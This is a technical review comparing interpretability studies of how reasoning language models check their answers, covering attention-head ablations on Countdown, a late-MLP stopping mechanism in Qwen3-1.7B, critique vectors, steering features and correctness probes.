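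The Countdown model's heads also became active again after each verdict, but the model seldom recovered. The difference may come from what the two models learned to write. The Countdown model almost always follows "(not 62)" with another attempt. The larger model learned from R1, whose training encourages it to reconsider its work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the use of "wait" in reflections rose suddenly while R1-Zero was training, and gives an example in which the model interrupts its algebra to re-evaluate it step by step. A model with this habit can naturally follow a contradiction like "= 62 (not 62)" by re-evaluating its work.

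Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the heads off for the rest of the response. If the model still wrote "Wait" and accepted the solution, other parts of the network must be able to do the check. If the model no longer recovered but could still write coherent text, the second check would depend on the same heads as the first.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of other models, which had 7 to 671 billion parameters. All of them corrected some of the errors, including models without special reasoning training, one of which wrote "Wait a minute" before checking its work. So the 14-billion-parameter model's recovery may not come from R1's examples. Giving the original Qwen2.5-14B the same five puzzles and ablation would test this.

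In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), however, R1 models given faulty solutions to school mathematics problems openly corrected fewer than 6 percent of them. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, they left the error in the reasoning and still gave the right final answer. A false "(not 62)" is probably easier to correct openly than a faulty calculation, because the model can find the contradiction in the text without redoing any arithmetic.

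### What happens at other thresholds

Lee and colleagues tried two other attention thresholds:

| Threshold | Result of switching off the selected heads |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% full success, 25% partial success |
| 5% | Mostly partial successes |
| 2.5% | The model much more often abandons the format |

At the 10 percent threshold that worked in the Countdown model, the ablation disrupted only about a quarter of the checks and almost never prevented the model from eventually accepting its solution. Lee and colleagues suggest that many heads with 5 to 10 percent of their attention on the target made up for the ablated ones.

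Those heads may have been contributing all along, or they may have contributed more only after the others were removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents the second possibility in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of compensation, though incomplete, for many single heads in later layers of a one-billion-parameter model. Measuring the weaker heads' outputs before and after the ablation at 10 percent would show which happened here.

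The 5 percent threshold is therefore between one that has too little effect and one that breaks the output. Lee and colleagues justify it by pointing to the longer prompt but report no independent test of where to set it.

### Prompt length, ancestry and damage

The longer prompt explains the lower threshold but not the large number of heads. Extra text usually reduces the share of attention that any one token receives. Suppose a head weights the target as heavily as 22 ordinary tokens. Among 200 ordinary tokens, the target gets about 10 percent of the attention, but among 1,200 it gets less than 2 percent. A head that just passed the test in the Countdown model would therefore fail even the 5 percent test with a prompt six times as long. Yet 552 heads passed, which suggests that attention to the target is much more widespread in the larger model, or that the examples draw attention to the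 target. Applying the 5 percent rule to the Countdown model with the same five examples would give a fairer comparison.

The similarities are less surprising because both models derive from the Qwen2.5 family, whose members share a basic design and a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens. The similar output vectors could come from similar pretraining rather than from learning to reason. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into Llama models, which would be a better test of how general these parts are. Llama 3's tokenizer encodes a number like 62 as a single token, so the model's heads wouldn't need to match the digits separately.

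The most serious problem is the size of the ablation, which switches off 351 heads, an average of about seven of the 40 in each layer. Setting a head's output to zero also removes any constant amount that the head normally adds to the hidden state, and these losses can add up across many heads. If each head's constant pushed the verdict towards "this" by 0.1 units, removing three heads would shift the verdict by a negligible 0.3 units, but removing 351 would shift it by about 35. The verdict could then flip without the model losing any information about whether the numbers match. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* used a gentler method called resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on other text and so roughly preserves these constants.

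Lee and colleagues compared their results with random sets of 552 and 351 heads, though they don't discuss how those sets performed. Three random heads in the Countdown model rarely include a target-attending head, but 351 random heads in the larger model include about 101 of them on average. If removing a random set did no harm, that would be good evidence that the choice of heads matters, but any harm would be hard to interpret. A more informative control would remove 351 heads that are in the same layers and attend strongly to one of the given numbers but not to the target. If the model still accepted its correct solutions, general damage would be unlikely to explain the failed checks.

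## Checks found in other reasoning models

The Countdown model ends its check with the word "this" or "not". Most reasoning models have no fixed format for the verdict, so researchers have to study another behaviour that depends on checking, such as ending the reasoning, recovering from a mistake or writing "wait". Which behaviour they study affects what they find, because the parts of a model that start a check may differ from the parts that determine whether an answer passes it.

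### Stopping when a stated answer matches

In July 2026 an experimenter investigated what makes Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, stop reasoning, using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection. The model ends its reasoning with a special closing token, so stopping is a choice of next token, like the Countdown verdict.

To find when the answer is settled, the experimenter first cut the reasoning at various points, added a cue such as "The final answer is", and made the model answer at once. The answer counts as settled from the earliest cut where the forced answer is correct and remains correct at all later cuts. When the experimenter paired each question with reasoning from a different problem, accuracy fell sharply, so the model wasn't answering from the question alone.

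The experimenter gives two figures for when the answer becomes available, "about halfway" through the reasoning and a median of around 30 percent. Other measurements don't settle which is right. In half of all traces in *Concise-9B* (2026), the answer is fixed within the first 36 percent of the thinking. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer, which is closer to the halfway figure. The models and definitions differ, but in all three, much of the reasoning comes after the answer is available.

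To test what leads the model to end its reasoning, the experimenter inserted a sentence stating an answer into the middle of the reasoning and recorded how often the closing token became the most likely next token.

| Inserted sentence | Traces that stop |
|---|---|
| The model's own correct answer, after the answer is settled | 94% |
| The same sentence with a different number | 8% |
| The model's own correct answer, before the answer is settled | 16% |
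| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| Random text that isn't an answer | 0% |

The first two sentences differ only in the number, so the model is responding to more than the form of a final answer. The third result shows that a correct number alone isn't enough to make it stop. The experimenter concludes that the model stops after stating an answer that matches one it has already computed internally.

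It is uncertain whether the model makes this comparison internally, because the reasoning may already contain a line such as 9 × 2 = 18 by the time the answer is settled. The check could then match the stated 18 with the 18 already written, much as the Countdown model seems to match its result with the target. *Concise-9B* reports that explicit statements of the answer come late, which makes an internal comparison plausible in some traces. Repeating the insertion test only on traces where the number hasn't yet appeared would separate the two explanations.

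Either kind of match tests only whether the model's answer is consistent, so a model that has settled on a wrong answer could state it, find a match and stop. In *Concise-9B*, the model does settle on wrong answers early. In traces that end wrong, 59 percent of the thinking comes after the answer is fixed, compared with about two thirds in traces that end correct.

If the model checks an answer only after stating it, that would explain some of the excess reasoning. The Countdown model avoids this delay because it writes a result and then a verdict after every attempt.

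### Late layers and the role of attention

The experimenter then calculated how much each component contributed to the closing token's logit. The MLP in layer 27 of 28 contributed about 40 percent, and the top eight components, including that one, contributed 71 percent. Most of the eight were MLPs, and attention heads contributed very little.

This may not be a real difference from Countdown, where switching off three attention heads disables the check, because the two studies measured different things. Dividing up the logit counts only what each component writes directly into the output. If a head changes what a later MLP does, the effect is counted as the MLP's contribution. The three Countdown heads are in layer 17 of 36 and seem to work largely through later components, so they might also score low on this measure.

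Attention must also play some part in Qwen3-1.7B, because the model writes the answer sentence before it computes whether to stop, and only attention can bring information forward from the number's tokens. It is not yet known whether a few heads do this or many. Ablating heads at the end of the answer sentence could help answer that.

Switching off the top four MLPs at sentence boundaries left the model unable to stop, although its reasoning stayed coherent. When the experimenter copied the hidden state from the real stopping point to an earlier sentence boundary, the model stopped there in about 99 percent of cases. The model therefore needs the late MLPs to stop, and the copied state is enough to make it stop. These results don't show that the MLPs compare the numbers, because a component that only turns a "match" signal into the closing token would give the same results.

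No single direction the experimenter tried could make the model stop at an ordinary sentence boundary. The best one recovered only about 20 percent of the effect of copying the full state, which was too little to put the closing token ahead of its strongest competitor. Steering worked when the model was already close to stopping, such as just after it had stated an answer, and strong steering could partly override the check on the number.

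This helps reconcile the finding with Countdown. Lee and colleagues added their "solved" direction just after an arithmetic result, where the model was already about to give a verdict. In both models, then, a single direction can influence a decision that is already due. In Qwen3-1.7B, it did not create a decision at a point where nothing in the text called for one.

The experimenter found the same kind of late MLP mechanism, at about the same relative depth, in Qwen3-8B and Mistral's Magistral-Small-24B. The tests included the harder MATH-500 problems. The Magistral result makes it less likely that the mechanism is specific to Qwen models.

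### Recovering from an inserted mistake

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* studies errors that the researchers inserted into the models' reasoning. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter model is the one in which Lee and colleagues had to switch off 351 heads.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers began the model's reasoning with an error, 3 + 4 = 6, and the model continued from it to get 10 eggs and $20. But after its reasoning ended, the model wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning the mistake.

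The R1 models silently recovered like this in more than half of the GSM8K problems and in 41 to 59 percent of harder problems from MATH-500. Qwen3-4B did so in only 20 percent of the GSM8K problems, partly because it openly corrected the error in another 43 percent.

The researchers attribute silent recovery to a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the model works out the answer again in its final response, without detecting anything. To rule this out, the researchers removed the question, leaving the model with only the faulty reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model still recovered 67 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when it could see the question.

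This test doesn't rule out a fresh calculation, because the faulty reasoning can contain the numbers the model needs. In the printed example, the reasoning still includes the facts that Janet eats 3 eggs and uses 4 for muffins, so the model can write 3 + 4 and complete the sum correctly. Even the smaller models in *The Validation Gap* do this when they fail to notice a wrong sum. Closing the reasoning immediately after the mistake left recovery about as common as before in the two largest R1 models and raised it from 20 to 81 percent in Qwen3-4B. We would expect this if the model redoes the sum, since less of the text then repeats the wrong result.

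Memorised answers are a less likely explanation, because the R1 models still recovered in 69 to 72 percent of cases after the researchers rewrote the problems with new numbers and settings.

### The critique vector

To find the proposed error signal, the researchers averaged each model's hidden states over the tokens of its final answer. They did this for runs in which the model had recovered from an inserted mistake and for normal runs on the same questions. The critique vector at each layer is the average difference:

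critique vector = average of (state after recovery - state in the normal run)

The logit lens shows that the vector favours "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and the Chinese for "but actually" in the largest R1 model. The Countdown vectors similarly promote "failed" and Chinese words for "incorrect". But "wait" and "but" prompt a change of course rather than express a judgement as "incorrect" does, and a model can change course without having found an error.

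Adding the vector to the hidden states made the models more likely to correct mistakes, and subtracting it made them less likely. On the GSM8K problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77 to nearly 90 percent when the researchers added the vector, and fell to just above 50 percent when they subtracted it. These opposite effects are good evidence that the vector plays a causal role in correcting mistakes, since general damage to the model would have lowered accuracy in both cases.

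The effect was smaller when the models had to identify a faulty step in someone else's solution. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, adding the vector improved error detection by about 5 percent in all four models. On a set of more varied reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 52 to 56 percent. In a few settings the steered model also marked more of the correct solutions as wrong, so part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to mark solutions wrong, whether or not they contain an error.

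Results on ordinary problems with no inserted errors are mixed, although the paper claims consistent gains. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model improved from 94.2 to 95.6 percent on MATH-500 but fell from 71.3 to 70.3 percent on GSM8K. The GSM8K baselines are also puzzling. Qwen3-4B scores 57.7 percent without steering here but about 96 percent elsewhere in the paper, so its rise to 62.9 percent with steering may partly reflect a problem with the test set-up.

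The vector worked best in the middle layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each model's best layer. The researchers chose that layer by the gap between adding and subtracting the vector on GSM8K training problems.

| Model | Layer | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21 of 36 | 25.0 | 42.4 | 63.7 |
| R1 distilled, 8B | 13 of 32 | 53.4 | 57.0 | 73.5 |
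| R1 distilled, 14B | 28 of 48 | 73.7 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 44 of 64 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 86.3 |

Steering had little effect in early and late layers. The readable words quoted above come from layer 29 in Qwen3-4B and layer 57 in the 32-billion-parameter model, well after the layers where steering worked best. Countdown has a similar gap, with the heads that disable the check in layer 17 and the first readable words for success in layer 27.

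Both studies examined the 14-billion-parameter model, so their findings can be tested together. Steering it works best at layer 28, and the output vectors for "success" and "failed" that Lee and colleagues list are in layers 30 to 44. Researchers could add the critique vector at layer 28 just before a Countdown verdict and record whether the "failed" neurons become more active. If they do, the two studies have probably found parts of the same mechanism.

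### Changing written checks in the Tower of Hanoi

In the models distilled from R1, a mistake in the written reasoning often did not change the final answer. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) finds that written checks do matter in a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. In the classic puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The study used gpt-oss 20b and 120b, two open-weight OpenAI models, which solved about 95 percent of the puzzles at high reasoning effort.

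Here verification is part of the reasoning text. The researchers corrected checks that the model had got wrong and corrupted checks that it had got right. Both changes affected whether the final solution was correct.

The tasks may explain why the results differ. A model can redo a short word problem in its final answer, but a long sequence of moves is much harder to reconstruct, so a wrong verdict partway through can misdirect the search. The Countdown model probably depends on its written verdicts too, since it usually kept searching after the ablation had made it reject a correct result.

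Each MLP layer in the gpt-oss models is a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many separate networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a particular component, and found a small set of experts that strongly influence verification. They could also make the model verify by combining the outputs of these experts.

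The experts and the Countdown model's valid vectors are both in MLP layers, but an expert is a whole network with many neurons, so the Countdown result is much more specific. The experts may also affect only whether a model starts a check, not whether the check accepts the right answers. To test this, researchers could change the experts only after a check has begun and count how many wrong moves the model accepts.

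### More checking on Countdown

The experiment with the most similar task is by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They steered the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on 1,024 Countdown puzzles. They found a steering direction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction in the model's hidden states.

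The researchers chose feature 30939 from the autoencoder's 32,768 features at layer 15. It responds to words such as "Oh!", and another language model summarised it as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. The researchers then added the feature's direction to the hidden state at every token.

| Steering strength | Puzzles solved | Change in checks per trace |
|---|---|---|
| -10 | 23.8% | -2.3 |
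| 0 | 27.1% | |
| +10 | 54.8% | +5.8 |

Accuracy doubled, and the model backtracked and set subgoals more often. Randomly chosen features had smaller effects. A random feature linked to conversation improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than a random feature without that link, so the large effect was mainly specific to the feature the researchers chose.

It's unclear how much of the gain came from checking. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that divides the effect into a direct part (0.228) and a part that passes through behaviours such as verification (0.066, or about 22 percent of the total). Accuracy also doesn't follow the number of checks closely. It rose by about 4.8 points for each check added with positive steering, but fell by only 1.4 points for each check lost with negative steering.

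Steering with feature 30939 may help mainly by keeping the search going. In Countdown, a model that tries more combinations has more chances to reach the target, even if its checks are no more accurate. If so, the feature is quite different from the "solved" direction of Lee and colleagues, which made their model accept wrong results and, in two of three examples, end the search.

Kim and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on Countdown, with rewards only for accuracy and format, can make a base model start questioning itself and shifting between viewpoints. Lee and colleagues trained their Countdown model with similar rewards, but it settled into two stock phrases.

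### Heads linked to "wait" and "alternatively"

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, looked for attention heads involved in checking and backtracking. They divided reasoning into steps and labelled a step "non-linear" if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They trained a probe on each head's output at the end of the step to predict this label. In the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, the probes for some heads were more than 85 percent accurate. The researchers call these "cognitive heads". They are more common in deeper layers, though some are in middle layers.

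The labels depend on keywords that the model has already written, so a head could reach this accuracy by detecting that "Wait" appeared earlier in the step. The steering results are therefore more informative. For the top 7 percent of heads, subtracting each head's average output on non-linear steps made such steps rarer, and adding it made them more common. In one example, the model normally took 17 steps to reach the right answer. It took 12 with the subtraction and 45 with the addition. Changing the 7 percent of heads with the lowest probe accuracy had almost no effect on the number of steps.

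The cognitive heads control how often the model reconsiders, but the experiment doesn't test whether they compare an answer with anything. The Countdown heads instead affect whether the model accepts a result, at a point where it always gives a verdict. A head could do both, and measuring how the cognitive heads respond to correct and incorrect results would show whether any of them do.

Making the model reconsider less also helped. A refined version of the method, which suppresses the non-linear direction, raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics competition by 17.5 percent and cut its token use by 37.6 percent, the best result the researchers report. Kim and colleagues had improved accuracy by encouraging the same kind of behaviour. The two results are compatible if models benefit from more checking when they stop searching too early and from less when they keep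 rechecking a settled answer.

### Probes for correctness

Other researchers have looked for a general signal of correctness without tracing the parts of the model that produce it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied five R1 distilled models and QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained by reinforcement learning. They divided the reasoning into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer and used another language model to label each answer as correct or incorrect. They then trained a probe to predict that label from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the chunk.

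The probes mostly had an AUC above 0.7, and above 0.9 for the largest Qwen-based model on competition problems. Their scores were fairly well calibrated, so answers that a probe rated 80 percent likely to be correct were right roughly 80 percent of the time. Stopping the reasoning once the score was high enough cut token use by up to 24 percent without reducing accuracy.

The signal didn't transfer to every kind of problem. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUC of 0.80 on harder mathematics but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, close to chance. A probe trained on an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model also did worse, which the researchers take as a sign that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. But the ordinary model wrote short solutions, so the probes were applied to different kinds of text.

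These traces contain several intermediate answers, most of them correct in strong models, but the model often continues with "wait" after stating one. The stopping result from Qwen3-1.7B is therefore limited, because a stated answer that matches the model's own computation isn't always enough to stop it. The form of the statement may matter, since the sentences inserted in the stopping experiment announced a final answer.

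*ChainSearch* criticises the probes because they read only the last layer, after the model has done nearly all its computation, and were never used to change the reasoning. Its researchers tried to change the reasoning of a three-million-parameter model trained from scratch on a version of Countdown with six numbers and explicit backtracking. By the end of the reasoning, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94. But in one test, steering along the probes' directions at all 22 attention heads corrected 3 of 256 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong. Vectors that the researchers optimised to make correct answers more likely corrected only 5 and made 3 wrong.

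Yuan and colleagues extended their probing to nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, including the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, where the probe had an AUC of 0.85. They conclude that training for reasoning doesn't make the error signal control the reasoning. However, they report interventions only for two ordinary Qwen2.5 models, so the R1 result shows that the signal is present but not whether it affects the reasoning.

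Choosing heads by probe accuracy has a similar weakness. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) found that most heads contain information about whether a model will answer a mathematics problem correctly, but only a few are useful to steer. Steering the heads with the most accurate probes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 from 40.8 to 23.6 percent. Choosing heads instead by how strongly their output favoured the first words of correct answers raised GSM8K accuracy by an average of 16 points across three models.

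That improvement came from the steered models showing their working, not from better checking. The researchers had asked for short answers without explanation, but the steered models began with "To" and worked through the problem instead of stating a number at once. Although the direction separates right from wrong answers, steering with it mostly changed whether the model showed its working. The same could happen with any direction labelled "correctness", so researchers need to examine what the steered model writes as well as its score.

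### How the findings compare

| Study | Task and model | Parts found | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Countdown; Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning | Target-attending heads, late GLU vectors | Ablation, a few steering examples |
| Stopping experiment, July 2026 | Ending the reasoning; Qwen3-1.7B and two larger models | MLPs near the end | Inserted answers, ablation, patching |
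| *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* | Inserted errors; four models, 4B to 32B | A direction, strongest in middle layers | Probes, steering |
| *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* | Tower of Hanoi; gpt-oss 20b and 120b | A small set of experts | Edited checks, mediation analysis |
| Kim and colleagues | Countdown; R1 distilled, 8B | One feature in layer 15 | Steering |
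| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Mathematics; mainly R1 distilled, 1.5B | Heads, mostly in deeper layers | Probes, steering |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Mathematics and logic; six models, 1.5B to 70B | A signal in the last layer | Probes only |

The clearest common finding is that late layers convert the verdict into output tokens. In the Countdown model, words for success appear in the last ten layers, and in Qwen3-1.7B the MLPs near the end produce the closing token. This is partly expected, because late layers are closest to the output in any transformer. Interventions before those layers can also change the outcome, which is more informative. The three Countdown heads, the critique vector and the consistency heads in *The Validation Gap* all have strong effects around the middle of the network, which suggests that models often compare or reconsider there and express the result later.

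The studies differ most on how much attention heads matter. Heads are central in Countdown and minor in the stopping experiment, while the Tower of Hanoi study points to experts in the MLP layers. Some of this difference arises because Lee and colleagues searched for heads that attend to a known target, while the stopping experiment measured direct contributions to one token. Applying both methods to the same model would show how much of the disagreement remains. It would be easier to start with the Countdown model, because its heads are already known and only their direct contribution to "this" and "not" needs measuring.

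Steering along a single direction has had mixed results. It worked with the "solved" direction, the critique vector and feature 30939, which all change what a model is likely to write next, whether agreement, an objection or another attempt. It failed when researchers used it to improve the reasoning itself in *ChainSearch*, or to end the reasoning before the model had stated an answer. Steering towards "wait" can help if the model is able to fix its mistake when it checks again, as it usually is after 3 + 4 = 6, but it doesn't help the model find a solution that it isn't able to reach.
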